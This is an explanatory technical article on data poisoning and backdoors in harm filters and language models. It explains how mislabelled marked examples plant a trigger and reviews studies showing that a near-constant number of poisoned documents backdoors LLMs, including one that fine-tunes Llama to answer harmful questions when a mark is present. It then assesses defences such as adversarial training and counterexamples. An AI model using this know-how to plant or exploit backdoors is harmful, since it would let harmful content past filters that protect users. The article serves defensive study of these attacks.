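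More flexible rules can make exceptions even in a space that ordinary data fill. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a rule may switch between "safe" and "harmful" up to $d$ times. A rule can isolate one point by switching just before it and back just after, so if the true rule switches $s$ times, there is room for at least $(d-s)/2$ exceptions, rounded down. For example, if $d = 11$ and $s = 1$, there is room for at least five. Each exception can be a single point, which has zero probability under ordinary data.

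A learner can also limit its weights to make a faint mark harder to use. In the two-feature example, the gap between the ordinary messages and the true boundary is 1. Suppose every message must score at least 1 on the side of its label, and the weight vector can have length at most 1. The true rule, with weights $(1,0)$, meets both conditions on the clean data. But any rule that also fits the marked message needs a weight of at least 1 on $x_1$ and −2 or lower on $x_2$, so its length is at least $\sqrt5\approx2.2$. The learner therefore cannot fit all three points, and the remaining error is a warning that the data may be corrupt. Manoj and Blum's general version of this result requires a limit based on the gap in the clean data, and it covers only marks no larger than that gap.

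### How quickly networks fit wrong labels

Even if a class contains the exception, training has to find it. Gradient descent changes a neural network's weights, which can number in the billions, in small steps that each reduce the current error a little, rather than searching all the network's possible rules for the one with the fewest errors. As a result, the model fits some labels sooner than others.

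The 10,000 messages from before can be placed in the two-feature example, with 4,950 harmful messages at $(1,0)$, 5,000 safe ones at $(-1,0)$ and the 50 marked ones at $(1,1)$ with the label "safe". The model computes a score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and flags a message if the score is positive. Under logistic loss, a standard measure of error, each message pushes on the weights of its nonzero features with a strength equal to the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so this probability is 0.5 for every message.

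At the first step, the ordinary messages push $w_1$ up and the marked ones push it down, for a net push of 4,950. The push on $w_2$ is only 25, all from the marked messages. After this step, the model classifies every ordinary message correctly but still flags the marked ones. As $w_1$ grows, the ordinary messages push less because the model already classifies them correctly, but the marked messages keep pushing at nearly full strength. If each step changes the weights by the average push per message, the model starts to pass marked messages after about 1,400 steps.

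If the 50 mislabelled messages share no mark and each has its own peculiarity instead, only one message trains the weight for each peculiarity, so the model needs roughly 50 times as long to fit the wrong labels. The model learns faster when the mark is more prominent. If $x_2$ were 10 instead of 1 on marked messages, the model would pass them within about ten steps.

Real networks also fit random wrong labels later in training than correct ones. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) took one image of a handwritten 0 and one of a handwritten 1, and made 4,000 training examples by adding random variation to the pixels. They reversed a random share of the labels. By iteration 20, the network fitted the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, and by iteration 160 it fitted all of them. When the added variation was very small, the network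 could not fit the wrong labels, because the mislabelled images were almost identical to correctly labelled ones. Like the linear model, the network needed a feature that distinguished the mislabelled examples from the rest.

The evidence on marked examples is less clear. An early study found that networks were more accurate on clean examples than on poisoned ones at the start of training, as they are with random noise. But *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), which aims to train clean models directly on poisoned data, points out that this study covered only one simple type of attack. In the linear calculation, too, the delay depends heavily on how prominent the mark is. A developer who stops training early may avoid most random errors, but cannot assume the model will learn a backdoor equally late.

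### How fitted random noise creates weak points

A model that fits random wrong labels can become easier to fool, even though those labels don't give a sender a mark to copy. Researchers measure this vulnerability with adversarial risk, the share of inputs for which some change of size at most $\rho$ leads to a wrong answer.

Sanyal and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in their two-digit experiment. With moderate pixel variation, the network made almost no errors on new images over a range of noise rates, but its adversarial risk rose sharply. Most of the altered images it misclassified were close to mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. The network had learned the wrong labels for those examples and applied them to nearby images too.

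Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, proved that with enough data this effect is unavoidable. Suppose that $N$ balls of radius $\rho/2$ cover all ordinary inputs, and that each training label is wrong with probability $\eta$. If the number of training examples $n$ satisfies

$$n \ge \frac{8N}{\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier that fits all the training labels has an adversarial risk of at least one quarter.

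With this much data, the balls that contain a good share of the ordinary inputs are likely to contain a mislabelled example too. Any two points in a ball of radius $\rho/2$ are at most $\rho$ apart, so a permitted change can turn a correctly classified input into the mislabelled example, which the classifier gets wrong. With 100 balls, 1% wrong labels and $\delta$ at 5%, the theorem requires about 660,000 examples.

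For realistic data, the required number of examples is far too large. Paleka and Sanyal estimate that explaining the effect on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, would take about $10^{784}$ examples, although the effect already appears with 50,000. They also show that no general theorem can explain it with far fewer, because for some high-dimensional data a classifier exists that fits exponentially many noisy labels and still resists nearly all small changes to its inputs. It does this by confining each wrong answer to a tiny area around the mislabelled example. Real networks appear to spread their wrong answers more widely, probably because of inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others.

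Human labelling errors seem to reduce robustness less than uniformly random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using labels chosen by majority vote among three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong. A network that fitted these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels, while uniformly random errors at the same rate did more harm. People tended to mislabel unusual images, which have few ordinary images close to them.

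An attacker can use the same mark on every input, whereas exploiting random errors requires searching for a suitable change to each one. In the two-feature example, even part of the mark is enough. The rule $x_1-2x_2>0$ classifies the harmful message at $(1,0)$ as safe once $x_2$ is raised above 0.5, although no training example has $x_2$ between 0 and 1.

### Whether the share or the number of bad examples matters

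The limits on learning with malicious noise depend on the corrupted share of the training set, while the capacity theorem depends on the number of marked examples. These results are compatible because Kearns and Li's adversary needed about as many false examples of a kind as there were genuine ones, and if ordinary data contain no marked messages, there are no genuine ones to match. All the marked messages then have wrong labels, whether the training set has 10,000 examples or a billion.

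The linear model shows how this could work during training. An unmarked message has $x_2=0$, so it never changes $w_2$. More clean data can protect the model only indirectly, by increasing $w_1$, the weight on content that the exception has to overcome. That weight grows slowly. If the model sees each message once, with a step size of 1, $w_1$ reaches about 9.2 after 10,000 clean messages and 13.8 after a million, so a hundred times as much clean data makes the weight only one and a half times as large.

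Manoj and Blum caution that VC dimension does not explain how neural networks generalise. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the number of bad examples matters more than their share of the training data in large networks.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran the largest such experiment at that time. They trained language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, from scratch. The models had from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in this study.

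Souly and colleagues added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in each training set. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of clean text per parameter, so larger models received proportionally more. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice that amount. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

A poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a mark, then gibberish, which played the role of a wrong label. A successfully backdoored model would write gibberish after the mark and normal text otherwise. To test this, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the mark, and compared the perplexity, a measure of unpredictability, of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the mark raised perplexity by more than 50.

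The attack failed on every model with 100 documents and succeeded on every model with 250 or 500. The table gives results for 250 documents and the usual amount of clean text. The perplexity figures are approximate, read from curves that Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the study, published with its own account of the work.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of tokens in poisoned documents | Increase in perplexity late in training |
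|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400–500 |

The poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of more than 20 from the smallest model to the largest, but the effect did not weaken. The timing also suggests that the effect did not depend on this share. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models began to change after 20 to 25% of training, when they had seen about 100 to 125 of them. With 250, the three larger models changed after 45 to 60% of training, when they had seen about 110 to 150, and the smallest changed after about 190.

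Model size and clean data increased together in this comparison, so their effects could have cancelled out: more clean text might weaken a backdoor, while larger models might need fewer poisoned examples to learn one. Extra runs with the smaller models help to separate these effects, because the amount of clean text varied fourfold while model size stayed the same. The backdoor still appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

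The capacity theorem accounts for only part of this. The number of examples it gives does not grow with the clean data, but it does grow with the VC dimension, which is generally larger for larger networks. Souly and colleagues did not find that larger networks needed more examples. Both results can hold because the theorem gives a number that is always enough, and a particular backdoor may need far fewer.

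### How far the constant number extends

Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published its intermediate versions. They resumed its training with documents that switched from English to German after a mark. At poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5%, the attack success rate depended mainly on how many of these documents the model was trained on. A poisoned version scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard tests of language ability.

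The model had to see more poisoned documents, however, when they were packed densely into the same batches (the groups of documents that a model processes before each change to its weights). In one test every document in a batch was poisoned, and the attack took four batches, or about 4,000 documents. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, and dense batches use up many documents in few steps. In those tests, too, the amount of earlier clean training made little difference. Versions of Pythia that had gone through 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches all learned the backdoor in four poisoned batches.

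The experiment closest to a harm filter used fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful questions unless a mark was present. Each training set contained harmless material and equal numbers of unmarked harmful questions with refusals and marked ones with harmful answers. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of marked examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

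One of these models learned from 1,000 examples, 100 of them marked. It answered 96% of marked harmful questions and refused every unmarked one. When the researchers replaced the mark with a similar one, the model refused 93% of the time, so it had learned a fairly precise exception rather than a general willingness to answer.

Souly and colleagues fitted a curve to the Llama results in which the number of marked examples needed for a given success rate grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the training set's size. On this curve, a hundredfold increase in data adds only three or four examples to the number needed. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit about as well, so the curve is not a safe guide to much larger training sets.

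The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered much more. In tests with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the switch to German, reducing it by a factor of 16 raised the number of examples needed for a success rate above 80% from 20 to 90. With the learning rate fixed, the number needed stayed between 50 and 90 for training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one behaviour and one way of training. The more general finding is that the number needed hardly depends on the amount of clean data.

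Writing gibberish is also a low-stakes behaviour. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text). A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety measures. Earlier researchers had found these more complex behaviours harder to plant.

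Later training can also weaken a backdoor. When researchers continued training the Pythia model on clean text alone, the success rate of the language switch declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned documents into the data. A short round of training on correct responses also greatly weakened the language switch. In the Llama experiments, the success rate fell close to zero when all the marked examples came first and 100,000 harmless examples followed. Souly and colleagues did not put their pretrained gibberish models through realistic safety training, so the backdoor that 250 documents planted during pretraining may not survive in a finished assistant.

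## Why defences against adversarial examples depend on correct labels

A backdoored filter changes its answer when a sender adds a mark that should make no difference. Adversarial examples exploit a similar weakness, since a small and irrelevant change is enough to flip the model's answer. Methods that keep a model's answers stable under such changes sometimes remove backdoors as well. But training with these methods still treats the given labels as correct, so if the labels are wrong, the model's answers can be stable and wrong.

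### Where the label enters

Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a measure of its error, on each training example as it stands. Adversarial training first searches for the worst variant of the example within an allowed range, and then lowers the loss on that variant. In symbols, it solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{x_i'\in\mathcal{B}(x_i)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i'),\,y_i\big),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{B}(x_i)$ is the allowed range around the input $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the loss. The search usually takes a series of small steps that each raise the loss. After every change to the weights, it starts again, so the model keeps meeting new variants.

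The maximum varies only the input, so every variant keeps the label $y_i$. Training on a harmful message labelled "harmful" therefore teaches the model to flag that message and everything near it, but if a marked harmful message is labelled "safe", the model learns to let it and everything near it pass.

The robust loss is the error rate when an adversary may replace each input with its worst allowed variant. On training data, an "error" again means a prediction that disagrees with the given label.

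### When two ranges overlap

In the two-feature example, 4,950 harmful messages are at $(1,0)$, 5,000 safe ones are at $(-1,0)$, and the 50 harmful ones that carry the mark are at $(1,1)$ and labelled "safe". Let the allowed range be every point within a distance $r$ of the original.

If $r$ is 0.4, the ranges around the three positions don't overlap, so a model can match every label throughout its range. The backdoored rule "harmful if $x_1-2x_2>0$" does this. Its boundary is 0.447 from each position, so its robust loss is zero, and no other straight boundary that fits the labels is farther from all three. The true rule has a robust loss of 0.5% because it disagrees with the labels on the 50 marked messages. At this radius, adversarial training therefore favours the backdoor, just as ordinary training does. It also guarantees that the backdoor works with a fainter mark, such as one that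 puts the message at $(1,0.7)$.

Once $r$ exceeds 0.5, the ranges around $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ overlap. The point $(1,0.5)$ is in both, but the model can give it only one answer. If the model flags it, all 50 marked messages count as errors. If the model passes it, the 4,950 ordinary harmful messages count as errors instead. The lowest possible robust loss is therefore 0.5%, and a model can reach it only by contradicting the wrong labels in the overlap.

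For a linear model, which can only draw straight boundaries, the conflict starts at a smaller radius, 0.447. When trained with logistic loss, the model starts to flag the marked messages once the radius passes about 0.47. At a radius of 0.6, it learns roughly the rule "harmful if $x_1-0.4x_2>0$", which gives a marked harmful message a score of 0.6, well above the cutoff of 0.

A more flexible model may still keep the exception. If $r$ is 0.6, a model that flags only the messages within 0.6 of $(1,0)$ has a robust loss of 0.5%, the same as the true rule's, yet it passes the marked messages at $(1,1)$. Those messages already count as errors because the model flags some of their variants near $(1,0)$, so its answer at $(1,1)$ no longer affects the robust loss. That answer matters again only when $r$ reaches 1 and the range around an ordinary harmful message includes the marked version. But at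 that radius the ranges around $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ also touch, and at any larger radius the correct labels conflict.

A developer who suspects the second feature can choose a better range, in which $x_2$ may change by up to 1 and $x_1$ may not change at all. The marked version of every ordinary harmful message is then an allowed variant with the label "harmful". Passing marked messages causes 4,950 errors and flagging them causes 50, so training favours flagging them despite the wrong labels.

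This choice of range adds information missing from the labels, because it amounts to assuming that $x_2$ never changes the true class. The method still needs correct labels on the unmarked harmful messages. If the labellers had called those safe too, adversarial training would spread their mistake instead of correcting it.

### Robust loss as a warning

Manoj and Blum turn this reasoning into a test for corrupted data. They assume that the developer knows which marks are possible, has enough data and can find the rule with the lowest robust loss over those marks. If that loss is low, the rule also resists marks on new inputs. If it is high, the developer can reject the training set. In the example, a rule that passes marked harmful messages would have a robust loss of at least 49.5%, so the developer would notice it. Manoj and Blum warn that finding the rule with the lowest loss may take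 too much computation in some cases.

They tested the idea on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, where these assumptions might not hold. They chose a target digit, added a faint mark to images of other digits, labelled those images as the target and mixed them into the training set. The mark changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was also the limit on changes in adversarial training. The table shows their results when the target digit was 0.

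| Share of training images with the mark and a wrong label | Attack success, ordinary training | Attack success, adversarial training | Training error, adversarial training | Robust loss on training data, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 0% | 7% | 13% |
| 15% | 100% | 1% | 17% | 24% |
| 20% | 100% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| 30% | 100% | 5% | 33% | 41% |

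Ordinary training gave a training error of 1% at every level of corruption, so the network had fitted the wrong labels. With adversarial training, the training error rose by about the share of labels that were corrupted, which suggests that the network did not fit most of the wrong labels. The results for the other nine target digits were similar, with an attack success rate that never exceeded 6%.

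The robust loss rose with the amount of corruption, as the theory predicts, but it would be a poor way to detect a small attack. Even clean data gave a robust loss of 9%, and Manoj and Blum estimated the loss from 5,000 images, which leaves an uncertainty of about two percentage points. If 0.5% of the labels were wrong, as in the filter example, the loss would probably rise by about half a point, too little to detect given that uncertainty. The robust loss also can't reveal an attack after ordinary training, because it was then 100% even on clean data.

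The conditions of these trials favoured the defence. The allowed range was large enough to cover the mark, and Manoj and Blum chose MNIST partly because a network can be reasonably robust on it.

### Why other experiments found stronger backdoors

By contrast, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) reported in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* that making a network more robust to adversarial examples also made it more vulnerable to backdoors. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, suggests a narrower reading, in which robust models rely on different features and therefore learn backdoor marks more readily when the marked examples have labels that fit their content. One reviewer considered the paper's analysis of the cause too preliminary.

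The narrower reading makes sense because a clean-label mark doesn't conflict with nearby examples. Suppose harmful and safe messages differ only slightly in content, at $(0.3,0)$ and $(-0.3,0)$, and an attacker marks 50 safe messages, moving them to $(-0.3,1)$. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.4 makes content unreliable as evidence, because the ranges of the harmful and safe messages overlap. But a marked message keeps at least 60% of its mark under any allowed change, so the mark remains reliable evidence of a safe label.

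Gao, Wu and colleagues (a different group from Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, who studied targeted poisoning) tested how much the size and type of the allowed change matter in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022). They trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. In one attack, they added a small patch to 0.5% of the training images, all of which belonged to the attacker's target class and so were correctly labelled.

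When pixel changes were limited to 12 steps on the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale (12/255), the attack still succeeded every time. At smaller limits, the attack became more successful as the limit rose, in line with Weng and colleagues' finding. At 16/255, its success fell to nearly zero, but accuracy on unmarked images was only about 70%. Spatial changes, which shift pixels slightly instead of altering their brightness, stopped the attack with less loss of accuracy.

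| Training, with a clean-label patch in the data | Accuracy on unmarked images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Worst-case pixel changes up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Worst-case pixel changes up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Worst-case spatial changes | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Random spatial changes | 83.7% | 45.0% |

The last two rows have similar accuracy, so the benefit came from searching for the worst change rather than from distortion itself. Gao and colleagues suspect that spatial changes work because they easily distort a patch. A patch greatly alters a few pixels, so small changes in brightness leave it recognisable.

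Two other attacks in the study mislabelled 5% of the training images. One blended a pattern into the whole image. Adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 4/255 reduced this attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%, with an accuracy of 87.2%, but training with spatial changes reduced the success rate only to about 80%. The other attack warped the image slightly, and every type of adversarial training tested worked against it.

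Since a developer won't know the type of mark in advance, Gao and colleagues combined pixel and spatial changes. In an attack that put a patch and a wrong label on 1% of the images, the combination reduced the success rate from 100% to 2.6%. Over seven attacks, the average success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell from about 76% to 56%, and one attack still succeeded 23% of the time.

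Gao and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat adversarial training, but its success rate stayed below 3%. This is only weak evidence of safety, because the same method reached at most 49% against ordinary training, and they attribute its failure to the difficulty of the optimisation problem. The later journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* concludes that adversarial training with common types of change is effective only against certain marks.

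These results are consistent with Manoj and Blum's, given the difference in the size of the allowed changes. On MNIST the allowed changes covered the whole mark, but a change of 12/255 is far too small to remove a high-contrast patch. The labels also differed, so the 100% success rate at 12/255 doesn't show what would happen to a mislabelled patch at that budget.

A developer who knows which feature to distrust can get a much better result. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) used a two-class dataset in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a photograph, and both halves indicate the class. An ordinarily trained network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy fell to 49% when the researchers randomised them. An earlier team had reached 52% using adversarial training with equal changes to both halves. Tao and colleagues instead let the digit half change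 freely and kept the photograph fixed. The network then learned from the photographs and reached 91%.

### Labels that are correct for people but wrong for the network

So far, "correct" has meant that a label matches the true class. An experiment with altered images shows that a network can still learn something false from such a label.

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, 2021) started with a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. They altered every training image by at most 8/255 per pixel so that this network would misclassify it, but they kept the original labels. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person and was still labelled "dog". They then trained new networks on the altered images and tested them on unaltered ones.

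| Training data for a new ResNet-18 | Accuracy on ordinary test images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 94.6% |
| Images with random noise of the same size, original labels | 90.5% |
| Adversarially altered images, original labels | 6.3% |
| Adversarially altered images, relabelled with the first network's wrong answers | 79.0% |

The network trained on altered images with their original labels did worse than chance, since guessing would give 10% accuracy. It had learned its training data, classifying 99.99% of the altered images correctly, but it classified only about 6% of the unaltered versions correctly.

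Relabelling raised accuracy from 6% to 79%, although a person would call most of the new labels wrong. (A variant that used the first network's probabilities instead of a single class gave 76%.) Fowl and colleagues explain this by the features that networks use. When a picture of a dog is altered so that a network classifies it as a cat, the alteration adds features that help to recognise cats, although people don't notice them. If the picture is still labelled "dog", the new network learns that those features indicate dogs and classifies real cats as dogs. It learns a connection that also holds for ordinary images if the label is changed to "cat".

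Two further tests support this explanation. When Fowl and colleagues altered all the images of each class towards one chosen class, the new network confused the same pairs of classes on ordinary images. They also tested whether the first network's labels alone could pass on its knowledge, whatever the images contained, by training a network on pictures of house numbers labelled by the first network. It reached only 30% accuracy.

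The original labels therefore matched the features that people use but not those that the network used. By the definitions used for the filter, this is clean-label poisoning, since the label matches the true class, and a person who checks the labels will find nothing to correct. For the network, it works like systematic mislabelling, because one recognisable set of features always comes with the wrong class.

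Unlike a backdoor, the attack ruins accuracy on all inputs, which a developer would notice. The attacker also needs to control nearly all the training data. When 20% of the images were unaltered, accuracy was 88.2%, about the same as the 87.9% from training on those images alone.

### How far adversarial training prevents this

Against alterations of this kind, adversarial training comes with a guarantee. Suppose an attacker moves each training input by at most $\epsilon$ and leaves its label correct. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the original data and $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}$ the altered data. Tao and colleagues prove that every classifier $f$ satisfies

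$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}(f,\mathcal{D})\ \le\ \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f,\widehat{\mathcal{D}}),$$

where the left side is its ordinary loss on the original data and the right side is its worst-case loss on the altered data, with an allowed range of $\epsilon$. The original input is itself within $\epsilon$ of the altered one. A model that is right over the whole range is therefore right on the original too.

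The proof assumes that the attacker never changes a label. If a share $\beta$ of the labels is wrong, the left side measures disagreement with those labels, and the true error rate can be higher by up to $\beta$. With 50 wrong labels in 10,000, the difference is at most 0.5 percentage points, but the extra errors can all be marked messages that get through.

With correct labels, adversarial training works well in practice. Tao and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 in six ways, with a budget of 8/255. Ordinary training on the altered images gave accuracies of 9% to 61%, while adversarial training gave 83% to 87%. Adversarial training is about as accurate on clean data, at 85%, where ordinary training reaches 95%. Fowl and colleagues likewise reached 83% accuracy this way on one version of their altered images. They point out that adversarial training can reduce accuracy much more on large datasets.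 On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs, it lowers one standard network's accuracy from 76% to 48% even without poisoning.

An attacker who expects adversarial training can choose different alterations. *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that strengthens features that already agree with the correct label but are too weak to be reliable under attack. Suppose such a feature has an average value of 0.1 in the direction of the correct class, and the attacker raises it to 0.3 in the training data. Adversarial training with a budget of 0.2 can reduce it only to 0.1, so the model still relies on it. After deployment the feature's average is 0.1 again, and a change of 0.2 moves it to −0.1, which indicates the wrong class.

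In an experiment on CIFAR-10, researchers altered all the training images by up to 8/255 and used the same limit for adversarial training. Accuracy on ordinary images rose from 82.2% to 88.1%, so a developer who checked only that figure would see an improvement. Accuracy under a strong set of test-time attacks fell from 47.0% to 35.4%. Raising the adversarial training limit to 14/255 increased accuracy under attack to 48.6% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 80.0%.

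Tao and colleagues also prove that a budget of $2\epsilon$ is always sufficient against alterations of size $\epsilon$. The altered training input and the test-time variant are each within $\epsilon$ of the original input, so they are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. As before, the training input's label has to be correct.

### Certificates for wrong answers

Randomised smoothing provides a proof of stability for each answer. The developer adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose there are two classes, the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of noisy copies get the winning answer. Then no change to the input smaller than

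$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard normal curve with a share $p$ of the distribution below it. In practice the developer estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower value.

The true class does not appear in this formula, so a wrong answer can get the same certified radius as a correct one. For example, with noise of $\sigma=0.25$, the backdoored rule "harmful if $x_1-2x_2>0$" wrongly passes about 96.3% of the noisy copies of a marked harmful message at $(1,1)$, which gives a certified radius of 0.447. The rule correctly flags the same share of noisy copies of an ordinary harmful message at $(1,0)$, so that message gets the same radius.

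Smoothing may sometimes weaken a backdoor, because developers usually also train the model on noisy inputs, and noise can obscure a faint mark. In a test without certificates, Gao and colleagues added random noise to training images that included the blended pattern. Attack success fell from 98.5% to 56.9%, at an accuracy of 86.9%. Adversarial training reduced attack success to 4.6% at a similar accuracy.

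Developers can add the randomness to the training data instead of the input. The certificate then covers limited changes to that data but, like the voting certificates described earlier, does not guarantee that the answer is correct.

### Robustness scores from faulty test labels

A robustness score is the share of test inputs on which a model gives the labelled answer over the whole allowed range. If the test labels contain the same systematic error as the training labels, the backdoor raises this score, as it does ordinary test accuracy. The table uses the earlier 2,000 test messages from the faulty collection, including the ten marked, harmful messages labelled "safe".

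| Test | True rule | Backdoored rule |
|---|---|---|
| Radius 0.4, faulty labels | 99.5% | 100% |
| Radius 0.4, corrected labels | 100% | 99.5% |
| Radius 0.4, marked harmful messages only, corrected labels | 100% | 0% |
| Radius 0.6, faulty labels | 99.5% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.4, the faulty labels make the backdoored rule look perfectly robust. Correcting them puts the true rule ahead, but only by half a percentage point. A radius of 0.6 exposes the backdoored rule even with faulty labels, because every message is within 0.447 of that rule's boundary. It would not expose the more flexible rule that flags only messages within 0.6 of $(1,0)$, because that rule would score 99.5%, the same as the true rule.

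A test with correct labels can still mislead if someone has altered its inputs. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a network on images with 90% noisy labels. It classified 9.8% of ordinary test images correctly, but 100% after the researchers made small changes to the images that pushed it towards the right answers. Weng and colleagues also warn of a "false sense of security" when robustness measures consider adversarial examples but not backdoors.

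### From pixels to messages

The experiments above all used images, for which a developer can define the allowed range by how far each pixel may change or move. A harm filter reads text, where a small change in wording can alter the true class and a complete rewrite can preserve it. For example, a harmful request disguised as fiction may share few words with the plain request. A range that allows a few changed words would not include the disguised version, so adversarial training on the plain request would not apply the label "harmful" to it. The developer would need a disguised version in the training data, labelled by someone who recognised the harm.

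## What correctly labelled counterexamples change

A disguised harmful request labelled "harmful" is a counterexample to the rule that the disguise makes requests safe. How much these counterexamples help depends on how many mislabelled requests they have to outweigh and whether the model can tell the two groups apart.

### Rare groups and empty groups

A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a label and a feature that has no bearing on the true class. Researchers who study such links sort examples into groups by feature and label. For the 10,000 messages, the groups are:

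| | Labelled "harmful" | Labelled "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| No mark | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Mark | 0 | 50 |

The main problem is that no marked message in the table above is labelled harmful. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) calls this extreme case, where a group is absent from the training data, a perfect spurious correlation. Marked harmful messages are also rare, but this matters less. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 messages were harmful and all the labels were correct. This class imbalance might lead a filter to miss many of the harmful messages, because passing everything would already give an accuracy of 99%, but the data would still contain 100 correct examples of what to flag.

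A training set can lack unsafe examples of a concept even if every label is correct. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a safety classifier can learn to associate a concept with safety when its unsafe training examples don't include that concept, perhaps because the concept appeared only in safe examples.

Much of the evidence on counterexamples comes from image datasets in which one group is rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built one such dataset, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Because the labels are meant to be correct, a network that uses only the bird can fit every label. The filter's case is harder because its 50 wrong labels contradict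 the true rule.

### How many counterexamples outweigh 50 wrong labels

Suppose a model can recognise the mark but cannot divide marked harmful messages any further. This is so in the two-feature example, where they are all at $(1,1)$. The model must then give them all the same probability $p$ of being harmful. If $n_1$ of them have the correct label and $n_0$ the wrong one, their total logistic loss is

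$$-n_1\ln p-n_0\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest at

$$p=\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1}.$$

With 50 wrong labels and no counterexamples, $p$ approaches zero as training continues. With 10 counterexamples $p$ is 10/60, or about 17%, and with 50 it is 50%. A filter that flags messages when $p$ is above 50% therefore needs at least 51 counterexamples. If the threshold is 10%, six are enough, because 6/56 is 10.7%, but the filter will also flag more harmless messages.

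As before, adding ordinary messages does not help. They would increase $w_1$, the weight on harmful content, but training would lower $w_2$, the weight on the mark, by the same amount.

A developer who knows the mark can easily produce enough counterexamples. Adding a marked copy of each of the 4,950 ordinary harmful messages, labelled "harmful", raises $p$ to 99%. Harmless marked messages labelled "safe" would not help, because the wrong rule also labels them "safe".

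### How regularisation and earlier training change the count

Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, often with a penalty on large weights. Suppose training adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ to the total loss in the two-feature example. As long as $w_2$ is negative, the best fit then satisfies

$$p=\frac{n_1+\lambda|w_2|}{n_0+n_1}.$$

The penalty has the same effect on $p$ as correcting $\lambda|w_2|$ of the wrong labels. The table gives the result for the 9,950 ordinary messages and 50 wrong labels.

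| Counterexamples | No penalty | Weak penalty ($\lambda=1$) | Strong penalty ($\lambda=10$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 16% | 74% |
| 10 | 17% | 29% | 77% |
| 50 | 50% | 56% | 83% |

With the strong penalty, the filter flags marked messages even without a counterexample, because the large negative weight needed to fit 50 messages would add more to the penalty than it would take off the loss. But this result depends on how prominent the mark is. If $x_2$ were 10 instead of 1 on marked messages, a tenth of the weight would have the same effect, and the strong penalty would leave $p$ at about 2%. A strong penalty also overrides genuine exceptions, as the voting learner described earlier does.

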